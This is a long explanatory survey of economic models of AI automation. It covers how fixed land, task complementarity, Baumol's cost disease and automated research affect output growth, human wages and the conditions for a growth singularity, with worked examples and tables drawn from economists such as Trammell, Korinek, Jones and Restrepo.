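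That is not much use to people with no assets, and nothing in the model provides them with an income. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* lists dividends, government welfare and charity as alternatives to wages. AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means technology that can replace human workers in every task. The essay puts the chance of wages falling below human subsistence at roughly one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100, but these are the writer's guesses, not results from a model.

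People will always have a comparative advantage in something, meaning work at which they are least bad relative to machines. This guarantees only that they can gain from trading with machines, and the gain might not cover the cost of food. Korinek gives the example of horses, which still have a comparative advantage over humans in some tasks but lost most of their economic value to the combustion engine.

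Korinek proposes giving a small share of the extra output to the workers who lose their wages. If workers earn two thirds of all income at the start and output grows at Hanson's rate, paying them all their old wages ten years later would take less than 1 per cent of output.

The old wage might not buy the old standard of living, because machines would compete for the land that people use for homes and farms. If land always earns the same share of income, the rent on a given plot rises as fast as output, or 90-fold over those ten years. Payments would therefore have to keep up with rents, not just with past wages. But if land earns 5 per cent of all income, leasing half of the world's land for human use would cost 2.5 per cent of output, so poverty in this kind of economy would result from a failure to share output rather than from a shortage.

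### The growth formula with fixed land

Trammell and Korinek generalise the model. They write output as

Y = A F(K, L)^α W^(1−α),

where W is land and F combines machines and workers. Land earns the share 1 − α of income, and machines and workers together earn α. (One sentence in their paper gives the two shares the other way round, but the equations require this reading.)

Once machines can replace workers, F grows as fast as the capital stock, and in the long run the capital stock grows as fast as output. If technology A grows at the rate g, output growth is therefore g + α × output growth, which means that

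output growth = g/(1 − α).

The Solow multiplier also applies here, with a different capital share. Before automation, workers and land are both in fixed supply and capital earns a third of income, so technology growth of 1 per cent a year gives output growth of 1.5 per cent. After automation, only land is fixed. If land earns 5 per cent of income, capital's share (α) is 95 per cent, and the same technology growth gives output growth of 20 per cent a year.

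| Land's share of income | Long-run growth if technology grows by 1% a year | Time for output to double |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5% | 14 years |
| 10% | 10% | 7 years |
| 5% | 20% | 3.8 years |
| 3.3% | 30% | 2.6 years |
| 1% | 100% | 1 year |

Steady improvements in technology make growth accelerate forever in an AK economy, but with fixed land they produce a constant growth rate, and growth stops if technology stops improving. Trammell and Korinek regard the lack of acceleration as a technicality when land's share is small, because the constant rate is so high.

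But output growth can take a very long time to reach that rate. The earlier examples used a saving rate of 20 per cent and depreciation of 5 per cent. If the land share is also 5 per cent and a machine initially produces 0.4 times its own value each year, output growth starts just below 4 per cent and takes about 86 years to reach 10 per cent. A higher saving rate would speed up growth in the meantime but leave the long-run rate at 20 per cent. Within the lifetimes of people alive today, growth depends more on how productive the first machines are than on the formula for the long-run rate.

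### When human pay falls towards zero

If machines are perfect substitutes for workers, a worker can earn only what it costs to rent a machine that does the same job. That cost is the price of the machine multiplied by the return its owner requires. In the AK model, better machines lower the price and raise the return by the same proportion, so pay stays constant. With fixed land, the return eventually stops rising while the machine's price keeps falling, so pay falls too.

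How fast pay falls depends on how fast the machines improve. If they improve by 1 per cent a year, pay falls by 1 per cent a year and halves in about 70 years. At the rate Hanson assumed for computers, it halves every two years.

Growth and pay also depend on which machines improve. In their earlier survey, Trammell and Korinek consider a case where technology improves equipment, such as lorries and ovens, but not the robots that replace drivers and bakers. Pay then stays the same because the price of replacing a worker does. Suppose equipment earns a third of income and land 5 per cent. If equipment and robots both improve by 1 per cent a year, long-run growth is 19 per cent a year and pay declines, but if only equipment improves, growth is about 7 per cent and pay stagnates.

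When machines and workers are imperfect substitutes, each worker becomes a little more useful as machines accumulate, but the growing shortage of land pushes pay down. Under Trammell and Korinek's condition, pay rises if the elasticity of substitution between machines and workers is below 1 divided by land's share. This limit is 20 when land's share is 5 per cent and 5 when it is 20 per cent.

| Assumption, with land's share constant | Output | Human pay |
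|---|---|---|
| Perfect substitutes, and robots keep getting better | Grows | Falls towards zero |
| Perfect substitutes, and only equipment gets better | Grows more slowly | Stagnates |
| Perfect substitutes, and technology improves all production equally | Grows | Stagnates |
| Imperfect substitutes, with an elasticity below 1/land's share | Grows | Rises |
| Work that only humans can do earns a constant share of income | Grows | Rises with output |

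Even when land is scarce and machines can do most jobs, wages fall to near zero only if the machines are also extremely close substitutes for people and keep getting cheaper. Stagnant wages are much less alarming than wages near zero, since they can stagnate at a level that people can comfortably live on.

### Resources as essential complements

In all these cases, the elasticity of substitution between land and the other inputs is one, so enough machinery can always make up for a shortage of land. If the elasticity is below one, fixed land limits output, just as a fixed number of bakers limited bread.

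Trammell and Korinek describe a model with fixed land by Korinek and the economist Joseph Stiglitz. At first land is plentiful and earns little. Robots and equipment accumulate together, and output grows while wages stagnate. Eventually land becomes the bottleneck and output stops growing. Landowners then receive almost all income, and wages fall to zero. Redistribution would have to be much larger than Korinek's "small sliver", because people without land would need part of the landowners' income to eat.

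Trammell and Korinek think that such a hard limit is unlikely to matter in the foreseeable future. Natural resources earn less than 5 per cent of income, and this share is not rising appreciably. This suggests that resources are not a serious constraint today, but it is little help in estimating how far away the limit is. The following table shows the highest output that unlimited machinery could produce, using the CES function with a resource share of 5 per cent today.

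| Elasticity between resources and other inputs | Highest possible output, as a multiple of today's |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.1 |
| 0.5 | 20 |
| 0.8 | 160,000 |

Estimates of the elasticity for energy and other resources are often far below one over short periods and much higher over long ones. Trammell and Korinek infer that the resource share has probably stayed low only because people kept inventing ways to get more out of each unit. If so, long-run growth would depend on more such inventions. Korinek's example is the skyscraper, which high land prices encouraged builders to develop.

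The share of income going to resources would at least give some warning. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 and no resource-saving inventions, it would reach 10 per cent when output had doubled and 50 per cent when output was ten times today's level.

The physical limits look distant. Sunlight delivers energy to the Earth's surface more than 5,000 times as fast as humanity uses it. Rare-earth metals, which are needed for electronics, occur in low concentrations throughout the Earth's crust, so anyone with enough energy can mine and refine more of them. Korinek adds that nuclear fusion and, eventually, settlement beyond Earth could push the limits back further.

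But a 5,000-fold increase in energy use is only a little over 12 doublings. If energy use grew as fast as output, it would reach that limit in nearly 290 years at 3 per cent growth and in about 32 years at 30 per cent. The limit on sunlight could therefore end explosive growth within a generation unless the economy became much more energy-efficient or found other sources. It is no reason to think that explosive growth could never start, and an economy that levelled off at several thousand times today's output would not be stagnant in the usual sense.

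Over much longer periods, technology has to run into limits. Epoch AI calculates that productivity growth of just 1 per cent a year would multiply productivity by about 10^129 over 30,000 years, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once innovation slows permanently, more machine workers on the same land means lower pay, as it did for Malthus's farmers. The essay adds that ordinary infrastructure could become a bottleneck much sooner, since the world's computing power doubles every few years, while doubling the American railway network would be a huge undertaking. Until infrastructure caught up, it would act rather like fixed land and hold wages down.

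### Models in which output shrinks

Fixed resources can stop output from growing, but output falls only if the economy loses capital or leaves it idle.

Alex Imas (2026), in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, discusses one model of each kind. In "Robots Are Us", by Seth Benzell and colleagues, the economy loses capital through the mechanism Sachs and Kotlikoff described, with software in place of robots. Some people write code, which combines with capital to produce goods, and others provide services that only humans can perform. When code starts to last longer, programmers' pay rises at first. But the old code accumulates and leaves less for new programmers to do. Programmers move into services, and pay falls there too. Young people then have less to save, and the capital stock shrinks.

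In one simulation, income first rises by 7.8 per cent but ends up 4.2 per cent below where it started. Wages fall by 25 per cent and the capital stock by 65 per cent. The first generation gains at the expense of later ones. If the propensity to save is 0.85 instead of 0.2, welfare rises permanently. The long-run loss therefore depends on automation taking income away from savers, which fits badly with evidence from Berg and colleagues that people who live from capital save more than people who live from wages. Each period in the simulation lasts 30 to 40 years, so governments and pension funds would have plenty of time to react.

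In Imas's own model, capital sits idle when spending falls. Workers spend 90 per cent of each extra dollar of income, and owners, who already have most of what they want, spend 20 per cent. Together they also buy 38 units of goods regardless of income. If workers receive 60 per cent of income, total spending and output are 100. AI then cuts the workers' share to 5 per cent, while lower prices raise the fixed purchases only to 40. Output drops to about 52, even though the economy could produce more than before. Output would not have fallen if the fixed purchases had slightly more than doubled.

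The result depends on the assumption that the owners' unspent income disappears, whereas in Solow and AK models it pays for new machines. Imas also considers a version with investment, in which output falls to about 37, but only if interest rates cannot fall far enough for firms to use all the savings.

Imas concludes that AI probably won't shrink the economy. For that to happen, labour's share would have to collapse almost completely, governments would have to do nothing about it, and owners would have to run out of things to want, although people have kept finding new ones, from air conditioning to video games. He thinks weak demand and low saving are more likely to keep growth towards the lower end of current forecasts. The demand model supports giving money to people who will spend it, while "Robots Are Us" supports giving it to savers. Imas would address both concerns by giving every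 citizen a stake, which they could not sell, in a public investment fund.

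## Task models in which unautomated work holds back output

Task models divide production into many tasks and let firms assign each one to people or machines. This reflects the piecemeal way real automation happens. Software may read a hospital scan, for example, while a doctor still has to examine the patient and explain the result. The Solow, AK and Malthusian models mostly treat human work as a single input that machines can replace with varying ease.

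### From Zeira's model to weak links

The economist Joseph Zeira published the simplest model of this kind in 1998. As Aghion and colleagues present it, machines do the automated tasks, people do the rest, and a Cobb–Douglas function combines them all. The result is the familiar Y = AK^α L^(1−α), except that the capital share α is now the share of tasks that are automated. More automation therefore raises the Solow multiplier, 1/(1 − α). If technology improves by 1.33 per cent a year and the automated share rises from a third to a half, long-run growth rises from 2 to 2.7 per cent a year.

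On this account, two centuries of automation should have produced ever faster growth and an ever larger capital share, which contradicts the Kaldor facts. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo proposed one solution, in which people invent new tasks as quickly as machines take over old ones. Aghion and colleagues instead kept the list of tasks fixed and changed how the tasks combine. In their model, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is below one, so plenty of one task cannot make up for a lack of another, just as a restaurant with many dishwashers but no cook cannot serve meals.

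This σ is lower than ε, the elasticity between capital and labour, because a machine is a perfect substitute for a worker within an automated task, and because firms can give more tasks to machines when wages rise. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) therefore treat estimates of ε as an upper limit on σ and set σ to 0.3.

Economists call an essential task a weak link if slow progress on it limits total output. Michael Kremer's 1993 version of the idea, the O-ring theory, is named after the rubber seals that failed on the space shuttle Challenger. In Jones's example, a computer inverts matrices very quickly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

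### Baumol's cost disease

In 1967 the economist William Baumol described what happens when productivity rises quickly in one part of the economy and slowly in another. Coey (2025) illustrates this with houses and code. Suppose 100 workers produce both, and people always want one unit of code per house. A builder always makes one house a year. A programmer initially writes one unit of code a year, and that figure keeps doubling.

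| Code per programmer | Workers building houses | Output of each good | Rise in output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | — |
| 2 | 67 | 67 | 33% |
| 4 | 80 | 80 | 20% |
| 8 | 89 | 89 | 11% |
| 16 | 94 | 94 | 6% |

Each doubling of coding productivity raises output less than the one before, and output can never exceed 100. Nearly everyone ends up building houses. The price of a house rises from one unit of code to 16, even though builders work exactly as they always did. The "disease" in Baumol's cost disease is this rise in relative price.

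Coey points out that fixed proportions, which Baumol's original argument also assumed, are an extreme case. But workers drift towards building whenever σ is below one. If σ were above one, people would buy so much of the cheap code that workers would move into programming instead.

Computers fit the pattern. Jones and Tonetti report that computers' share of American business income rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 per cent in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3 per cent, even though computing power has grown enormously.

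### Why automation acts like better workers

One might expect automation to make capital more productive. Aghion and colleagues show that when σ is below one, it does the opposite. If machines do a fraction β of all tasks, one worker counts for as much as

(1/(1 − β))^(1/(1−σ))

workers in an economy without automation. Suppose 100 people share ten tasks equally, and machines take over five of them. Each remaining task now has 20 workers instead of ten, and only half as many tasks depend on people. With σ = 0.5, each worker counts for four. Meanwhile the same stock of machines has to cover more tasks, so there is less capital for each. Automation still raises output as long as there is more capital per automated task than labour per human one.

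This result may explain why B seems to have risen so much faster than the productivity of machines. The rise in B seen in the data may be largely automation, so inventors need not have favoured workers.

In this model, automation can also go on for centuries without changing the growth rate. If machines take over a constant fraction θ of the remaining human tasks each year, effective labour grows at θ/(1 − σ), which is 2 per cent a year when σ = 0.5 and θ = 1 per cent. People would do 37 per cent of the original tasks after one century and 5 per cent after three centuries, and the economy would still be growing at 2 per cent. In a simulation of this kind by Aghion and colleagues, labour keeps about two thirds of income even as its fraction of tasks approaches zero.

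Faster automation raises growth only up to a point, because the machines have to be built. In the earlier AK example, with A = 0.4, the capital stock could grow by at most 3 per cent a year. Automating 1.5 per cent of the remaining tasks each year would be enough to reach that rate. If tasks are automated faster than this, machines become the scarce input, the capital share approaches 100 per cent, and the economy becomes an AK economy.

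Steady growth requires automation to be the only kind of progress, but machines also get better at tasks they already do. Aghion and colleagues simulated an economy in which technology in general improved by 2 per cent a year and automation was just fast enough to hold the capital share constant, and growth kept accelerating. The results were closer to American experience when they alternated 30-year spells of automation with 30-year pauses, but they admit that economists do not know enough to say what determines the pace of automation.

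### Making some tasks infinitely productive

Suppose AI became infinitely good at some tasks and left the rest alone. Jones and Tonetti work out how much output would rise. In the CES function, Y^ρ is a weighted sum of each task's output raised to the power ρ, where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ. Under competition, a group of tasks earns a share s of income equal to its share of that sum. Since ρ is negative when σ is below one, a group whose output becomes infinite contributes zero. The sum shrinks to 1 − s of its old value, and output is multiplied by

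(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ)).

Software accounts for about 2 per cent of American GDP. With σ = 0.5, infinitely productive software would raise output by about 2 per cent. Jones and Tonetti also consider all cognitive work, by which they mean anything a remote worker could do on a computer. They assume that it earns half of labour income, or one third of GDP. With σ = 0.3, making it infinitely productive raises output by 19 per cent. (Their text has 18 per cent, but 19 is what the formula gives and also the figure that Conversable Economist quotes from Jones's essay.)

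This calculation holds the output of every other task fixed. It also assumes that the half of the workforce replaced by machines stays idle. In the following table, the third column shows the result if these workers move into the remaining human tasks and are as good at them as the people already there. The last column shows the result if the capital stock also grows until its ratio to output is the same as before, as in a Solow steady state.

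| σ | Other tasks unchanged | Displaced workers move | Workers move and capital catches up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | +19% | +48% | +169% |
| 0.5 | +50% | +100% | +300% |
| 0.75 | +238% | +368% | +1,500% |

*Rise in output when cognitive work earning one third of income becomes infinitely productive.*

The widely quoted 19 per cent is therefore closer to a lower limit than to a forecast, even for someone who accepts the low σ. But these are one-off gains. Spread over 30 years, even the largest would add less than 10 percentage points to annual growth, far short of the 30 per cent threshold. (Free cognitive work would also speed up research, which the calculation leaves out.)

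The effect on pay depends even more on whether displaced workers take up the remaining human tasks. With σ = 0.3 and equal pay at the start, electricians' pay rises by 78 per cent if former programmers stop working. If the programmers retrain as electricians, the number of people in the remaining human tasks doubles, equipment becomes scarce, and everyone's pay falls 63 per cent below its original level. At such low wages, firms would give some automated tasks back to people, which would soften the fall. Pay reaches 2.7 times its original level once capital has caught up, which takes decades in a Solow economy.

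The same logic applies within a single job. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists. There are now more radiologists, and they earn more. Jones explains that radiologists do more than read scans, so automating three quarters of their tasks can make the last quarter more valuable. But AI could automate an Uber driver's entire job, so he expects drivers' pay to fall.

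### Three long-run cases

What happens in the long run depends on the last few tasks. Jones and Tonetti distinguish three cases.

| Human tasks in the long run | Growth | Labour share |
|---|---|---|
| Some remain for ever | Slows to the rate at which people get better at them | Rises towards 100% |
| None remain after some date | Keeps accelerating as machines improve | Falls to zero |
| The remainder shrinks for ever but never disappears | Anything from steady to explosive | Can stay constant |

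Suppose machines can never do 5 per cent of tasks and become infinitely good at the rest. Compared with an economy in which people do everything, output is higher by a factor of 20^(σ/(1−σ)), which is 3.6 for σ = 0.3 and 20 for σ = 0.5. These figures assume, as before, that displaced workers stay idle. If they all moved into the remaining 5 per cent of tasks, each task would have 20 times as many workers, and the factors would be 72 and 400. In both cases, if people get only 0.5 per cent better at those tasks each year, as Jones and Tonetti assume, growth in income per person eventually falls to 0.5 per cent a year, a quarter of its present rate.

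Workers receive nearly all the income in the economy where machines do 95 per cent of the tasks, again for the reason Baumol gave: what the machines make is almost free.

If machines take over every task by some date, the economy becomes an AK economy with improving machines, and Jones and Tonetti call its growth explosive. In the intermediate case, some task always remains for humans, but it matters less and less. Growth is steady in one example of this case, the constant-fraction example of Aghion and colleagues, but Jones and Tonetti have found others in which it explodes.

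We cannot expect past data to show which case applies, because the three paths are indistinguishable for 75 years in Jones and Tonetti's simulation based on past automation. The disagreement is about particular kinds of work. Jones and Tonetti's candidates for tasks that will need people for at least several decades include rewiring a renovated building and looking after a confused patient with dementia at night. The blog Bayesian Investor predicts that by about 2030, AI will be more productive than people at any of these tasks that growth requires. It argues that AI has become general enough to learn new tasks without new insights, and that robots now mainly need more data, computing power and ordinary hardware engineering.

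The blog also argues that σ no longer matters once the weak links are not human. This is right about labour, but σ would still affect how fast machines could multiply. Suppose building a robot takes one unit of design and one of assembly, and a machine can do 100 units of design a year or one of assembly. The machine can then build 0.99 robots a year, and would still build less than one if it became ten times better at design. With a low σ, the A in the AK model depends mostly on what machines do worst, so superhuman performance at most tasks is weak evidence that A is high. The blog expects other limits, such as energy, to slow growth after 2030.

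### Bottleneck and supplementary work

Jones and Tonetti assume that every task is essential. Restrepo, in his paper on work after artificial general intelligence, distinguishes bottleneck work from supplementary work. Work is a bottleneck if unlimited growth in output requires unlimited growth in either the amount of that work or the value of an extra unit of it. His examples include producing energy, delivering goods and advancing science. Work is supplementary if the economy can keep growing while the amount of that work stays fixed and its price stays within bounds. He suggests crafts, hospitality, judicial work and possibly academic economics as examples.

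Restrepo assumes that computers can do any work at a finite cost, so in the model they eventually do all bottleneck work. If only people repaired power lines while computers did everything else, the value of an hour of repair work would rise without limit as the rest of the economy grew, and would eventually exceed the cost of the computation needed to replace it. Comparative advantage would not reserve the job for people, because the economy would need far more repairs than they could provide. The value of supplementary work may never rise above the cost of replacing it with computation, so people can keep doing that work, though at wages below that cost.

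Once computers share in all bottleneck work, output grows as fast as computing power, and the labour share cannot exceed the human share of all computation. Restrepo cites estimates of 10^16 to 10^18 operations per second for a human brain and 10^21 for all of today's computers. For eight billion people, the brains come to somewhere between 10^26 and 10^28, so human computation is still far ahead. If computing power kept doubling every ten months, it would catch up in about 14 to 19 years. (Raw operations are a crude measure, because an AI may need many more or many fewer than a brain does for the same job.)

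Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, questions the assumption that a finite amount of computation can do every task. Moravec's paradox is the observation that perception and movement are harder than logic and mathematics for machines but easier for people. Bara shows that workers can keep a constant share of income forever if no amount of computation can do some essential physical work.

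Bara's numerical example shows that the labour share can fall to zero if no task takes infinite computation to automate. It has one cognitive and one physical task, each earning half of all income, and the physical task takes ten million times as much computation to automate. Computers take over the cognitive task after 11.5 years, which cuts the labour share from 100 to 50 per cent, and the physical task after 92 years, which cuts it to zero. This 80-year interval assumes that computing power grows by only about 22 per cent a year. If it doubled every ten months, the interval would be about 19 years.

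An infinite cost is hard to believe, since the human brain controls a body on about 20 watts. A limit on total computing power, Bara's other route to the same result, seems more plausible. But the constant labour share also requires cognitive and physical work to combine in a Cobb–Douglas function. If the elasticity of substitution between them were below one and physical work always needed humans, the result would be Jones and Tonetti's first case, in which growth fades and workers end up with nearly all the income.

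### Whether new tasks keep people busy

These models assume a fixed list of tasks, but new tasks, such as repairing computers, have appeared since 1900. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, researchers can either automate old tasks or invent new ones. Automation makes labour cheaper, which makes it more profitable to invent tasks that use labour. The two kinds of research can then balance, leaving the automated fraction, the capital share and the growth rate constant. The capital share stays constant only if new labour-intensive tasks keep arriving, as OpenMind, a website run by the bank BBVA, points out.

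Jones and Tonetti object that new tasks would easily reduce output if tasks are complements. Someone has to do each additional task, because doing more of the others cannot make up for leaving it undone. With σ = 0.5, spreading the same workers over 10 per cent more essential tasks would cut output by 17 per cent, so no firm would want the new tasks. They prefer to treat inventions as new procedures for old tasks. Farmers have always tilled the soil, first by hand, then with an ox and now with a tractor that steers by satellite. On this view, typing figures into a spreadsheet is a new way of keeping accounts. They acknowledge that new products could bring new tasks, but leave that version for future work.

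New tasks help workers only if people do them better than machines for a while, as they did with computer repair. If an AI can learn a new job as quickly as a person, it could take that job from the first day. Those who expect new tasks to preserve jobs are also predicting ordinary growth, because in this model the same balance produces both.

### Reorganising production around the bottlenecks

In Jones and Tonetti's model, new ideas improve all machines by the same proportion, wherever the bottlenecks are. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, expects companies to direct their research at the bottlenecks instead. They would have a large incentive to do so, because as other tasks become cheap, the remaining ones earn most of the economy's income, and anyone who can automate them could capture a good part of it. This is a strong reason to expect faster progress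 on rewiring houses than history suggests, but it doesn't guarantee success. Health care and education have offered enormous rewards for decades and are still standard examples of Baumol's disease.

Coey also doubts that people and machines divide work as cleanly as the model assumes. An electrician might use AI to find a fault and then fix it by hand. If such tools made people 3 per cent better at the last human tasks each year, instead of 0.5 per cent, long-run growth in income per person would be 3 per cent even if those tasks were never automated. One could reply that finding the fault and fixing it are separate tasks, and AI has automated only the first. This keeps the model's clean division of work but makes its list of essential tasks rather arbitrary.

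Firms can also redesign products to require less of the scarce work. A builder who cannot find electricians might buy prewired rooms from a factory. Such changes make it easier to substitute one task for another, so σ should be higher over decades than over a few years.

The history of factories suggests that reorganizing work around a new technology takes time. In testimony to the US Senate Banking Committee, Rinehart (2026) cited the economic historian Paul David, who called the redesign of factories around electric power "long-delayed and far from automatic". Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning* likewise notes that the effects of earlier technologies showed up in economic data only years or decades later, after businesses had changed how they worked. If the elasticity of substitution (σ) is 0.3 over ten years and 0.75 over fifty, automating cognitive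 work could look like a minor improvement at first and eventually make the economy 16 times as large.

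## Models of automated research and the conditions for a singularity

The models discussed so far mostly take the pace of invention as given and describe how machines affect production. But AI can also do research. If better technology speeds up the search for further improvements, growth could accelerate even in an economy that still needs people in its factories and hospitals.

### Why ideas differ from goods

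A bakery that wants to make twice as much bread needs twice as many ovens and bakers, but it can keep using the same recipe, and so can every other bakery. Economists call ideas nonrival because any number of people can use one at the same time, whereas only one baker can use an oven at a time.

The economy has increasing returns to scale in capital, labour and technology together. Doubling capital and labour alone doubles output, but doubling technology as well quadruples it. Increasing returns have not caused explosive growth in modern times, plausibly because producing goods and ideas takes people, whose number grows slowly and does not depend on output. Aghion and colleagues show that once machines produce the ideas, the economy can accumulate every input to research, and increasing returns could then make growth accelerate.

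### Research that gets harder

The standard equation for research comes from a model that Charles Jones published in 1995:

growth rate of technology ∝ A^(−β) × L^λ.

A is the level of technology and L is the number of researchers. The exponent λ is usually at most one, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. If λ is 0.5, it takes four times as many researchers to double the pace of progress. From here on, the exponent β measures how much harder ideas become to find as technology advances, and is unrelated to the fraction of tasks that machines do. If β is 3, the same researchers make progress only an eighth as fast once technology has doubled.

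With a constant number of researchers, growth fades. Suppose λ is 1, β is 3 and technology is growing by 1 per cent a year. Growth falls to 0.5 per cent after 33 years and 0.25 per cent after 100. To keep it steady, L^λ has to rise as fast as A^β, which means that

growth of technology = (λ/β) × growth in the number of researchers.

In semi-endogenous growth models, technology comes from research inside the model, but its long-run pace depends on population growth, which the model takes as given. The ratio λ/β is called the returns to research. The best-known estimate for the whole economy is roughly one third, which means that if the number of researchers grows by 3 per cent a year, technology improves by 1 per cent a year. The number of researchers can grow faster than the population for a while, as a larger share of people go into research, but not forever.

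### When machines do the research and people do the rest

Trammell and Korinek next let capital replace researchers while production still needs people. Output is then proportional to A × L, where L now stands for the whole workforce. Capital grows in line with output, so it is also proportional to A × L. Putting capital in the researchers' place gives

growth rate of technology ∝ A^(−β) × (AL)^λ = A^(λ−β) × L^λ.

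An advance in technology now makes the economy richer, which pays for more research machines, but it also leaves harder problems for them to solve. If λ is greater than β, the first effect is stronger and growth is hyperbolic.

If λ is at most one, a singularity requires a β below one, meaning that doubling technology makes research less than twice as hard. Aghion and colleagues prove that fully automated research leads to infinite income at a finite date even when people still produce all the goods, but their proof assumes a β below one (φ above zero in their notation) and a λ of one. The same economy has no singularity if β is 3.

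If λ/β is one third, automating all research has a surprisingly small long-run effect. It raises steady technology growth from λ/β times population growth to λ/(β − λ) times population growth, or from one third of population growth to one half. If the population grows by 1 per cent a year, technology growth rises from 0.33 to 0.5 per cent a year.

Growth would be much faster during the transition than in the long run. Suppose technology is growing by 1 per cent a year when machines take over, λ is 1, β is 3, and research effort immediately increases tenfold. Technology growth jumps to 10 per cent, then falls to 3.6 per cent after ten years and 1.2 per cent after fifty, and eventually approaches 0.5 per cent. After fifty years, technology is 3.7 times as advanced as at the start, compared with 1.6 times if growth had stayed at 1 per cent. A thirtyfold increase in research effort would raise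 technology growth to 30 per cent, but it would fall below 20 per cent within a year.

The size of the surge would depend on how many artificial researchers the world's chips could run. Trammell and Korinek calculate that the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could support about 10 million, roughly the number of human researchers, if AI software were as capable and efficient as a brain performing 10^15 operations per second. If the brain instead performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations per second, the range Restrepo cites, the same chips would support between 10,000 and 1 million. In either case, spending on information-processing equipment could rise a good deal, since it accounts for less than 2 per cent of American GDP.

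λ/β would plausibly be higher for machines than for human researchers. More money for human research buys more separate brains, which communicate slowly, while more money for AI can also buy larger systems whose parts work closely together, which would raise λ. If ideas get harder to find partly because nobody can keep enough existing ideas in mind to combine them, β could be lower for a larger AI. Laboratories could also run many copies of their best system, whereas expanding a human profession may bring in less talented people.

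Some knowledge comes only from doing things in the real economy, such as running a factory or treating patients. A million AI engineers might still have to wait for a new type of engine to accumulate hours in service. Research would then depend on the size of the economy as well as the number of researchers.

Even a temporary surge could have permanent effects, because some of the extra research would probably go into automating production.

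### Capital in both production and research

Suppose now that capital contributes to both activities. Trammell and Korinek hold the population constant and write

Y ∝ A × K^α, and growth rate of technology ∝ A^(−β) × K^ξ.

Here α is capital's share in production and ξ is the exponent on capital in research. If capital grows in line with output, K is proportional to A × K^α, and therefore to A^(1/(1−α)). Substituting this into the research equation gives

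growth rate of technology ∝ A^(ξ/(1−α) − β).

Growth is hyperbolic if the exponent is positive, so the condition is

ξ/(1 − α) > β.

The factor 1/(1 − α) is the Solow multiplier again, but here the extra capital also speeds up research. If ξ is 1 and β is 3, a singularity requires a capital share above two thirds, about twice the usual level in rich countries.

| Capital share α | Value ξ must exceed if β = 3 | Years to the singularity if ξ = 1 |
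|---|---|---|
| One third | 2 | Never |
| Two thirds | 1 | Never (steady growth) |
| 0.7 | 0.9 | 300 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 50 |
| 0.95 | 0.15 | 6 |

*The last column assumes that technology initially grows by 1 per cent a year and that capital always keeps pace with output.*

An economy can meet the condition for a singularity centuries before anything dramatic happens. The dates are also too early, because investment takes time. The last row, for example, would require capital to grow by 20 per cent a year from the start.

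Aghion and colleagues derive an equivalent condition and interpret the exponents on capital as the fractions of tasks that machines do. Under this interpretation, a singularity doesn't require complete automation. It could still occur with a β of 3 if machines did all research tasks and 70 per cent of production tasks. This result assumes that tasks combine in a Cobb–Douglas function. If tasks are complements, as in the weak-link models, the remaining human tasks limit output, and the condition is again λ > β.

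If machines can replace workers throughout production, α is effectively one, and growth is hyperbolic for any positive ξ, however large β is. In such an AK economy, capital grows exponentially even without new ideas, so research effort does too. That is enough to keep finding new ideas even if the difficulty of finding them rises at a constant rate, and each new idea makes capital grow faster. Automating production therefore raises the likelihood of a singularity more than automating research does.

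| What machines can do | λ/β below one | λ/β equal to one | λ/β above one |
|---|---|---|---|
| All research, but not production | Steady growth if the population grows | Double-exponential growth if the population grows | Hyperbolic growth |
| All research and production | Hyperbolic growth | Hyperbolic growth | Hyperbolic growth |
| All research and production, but a fixed resource is an essential complement | Growth eventually slows | Steady growth | Hyperbolic growth |

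(In a footnote to their own summary table, Trammell and Korinek define the strength of feedback as λ/(λ − β). This appears to be a misprint for λ/β, since the printed formula would mean dividing by zero in the middle case.)

In the bottom row, output can grow only as fast as people or machines find ways to use the resource more efficiently. Growth would still accelerate at first because resources earn a small share of income today, and it would slow only after that share had risen substantially. With a Cobb–Douglas function and a resource share of 5 per cent, the resource would prevent a singularity only if capital mattered very little in research.

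### The software loop

Building chip factories takes years, but better software can make existing chips do more research almost at once. In this loop, A stands for the efficiency of AI software. Ord shows how it follows from Jones's equation. The amount of research labour is C × A, where C is the computing power devoted to research. With C constant,

growth rate of software efficiency ∝ A^(λ−β).

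The condition for hyperbolic growth is again λ > β, but the feedback loop can now run without any increase in output or investment. Here λ and β are the values for software, which may differ greatly from those for the whole economy. Some published estimates of λ/β for software are above one and others below.

Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) states the test in terms of doublings. Each time cumulative research doubles, the efficiency of software doubles λ/β times. If λ/β is more than one, the better software supplies more than enough extra labour for the next doubling, so that doubling takes less time.

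| λ/β | Each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings if the first takes a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 35% longer | 53 years |
| 1 | The same | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 6.3 years |
| 2 | 29% shorter | 3.3 years |

*Calculated with λ = 1. Ten doublings make software about 1,000 times as efficient.*

Raising λ/β from 1 to 1.2 gives the equation a singularity, but it shortens the time to the first thousandfold improvement in software efficiency by less than four years. The difference between 0.7 and 1 affects that time far more. Even with λ/β at exactly 1, which gives no singularity, software would become 1,000 times as efficient in a decade.

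Ord points out that this models a labour explosion rather than an intelligence explosion, because the number of equivalent researchers grows but their intelligence does not. He therefore regards it as something of a lower bound, since AI could also work on improving its intelligence.

### Technological and economic feedback

Research machines can multiply in two ways. With technological feedback, better technology lets the same machines do more research, as in the software loop. With economic feedback, better technology raises output, which pays for more machines. In an economy with both,

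growth rate of technology ∝ A^(−β) × (AK)^ξ,

and the condition for hyperbolic growth is

ξ + ξ/(1 − α) > β.

The first term is the technological feedback and the second is the economic feedback. With ξ = 1 and β = 3, the capital share needed for a singularity falls from two thirds to one half.

Davidson and colleagues extend this reasoning to a network of research sectors, in which progress or automation in one sector makes research in others more productive. Growth becomes explosive, by which they mean super-exponential, when technological and economic feedback together overcome diminishing returns, even if no single sector could do so alone.

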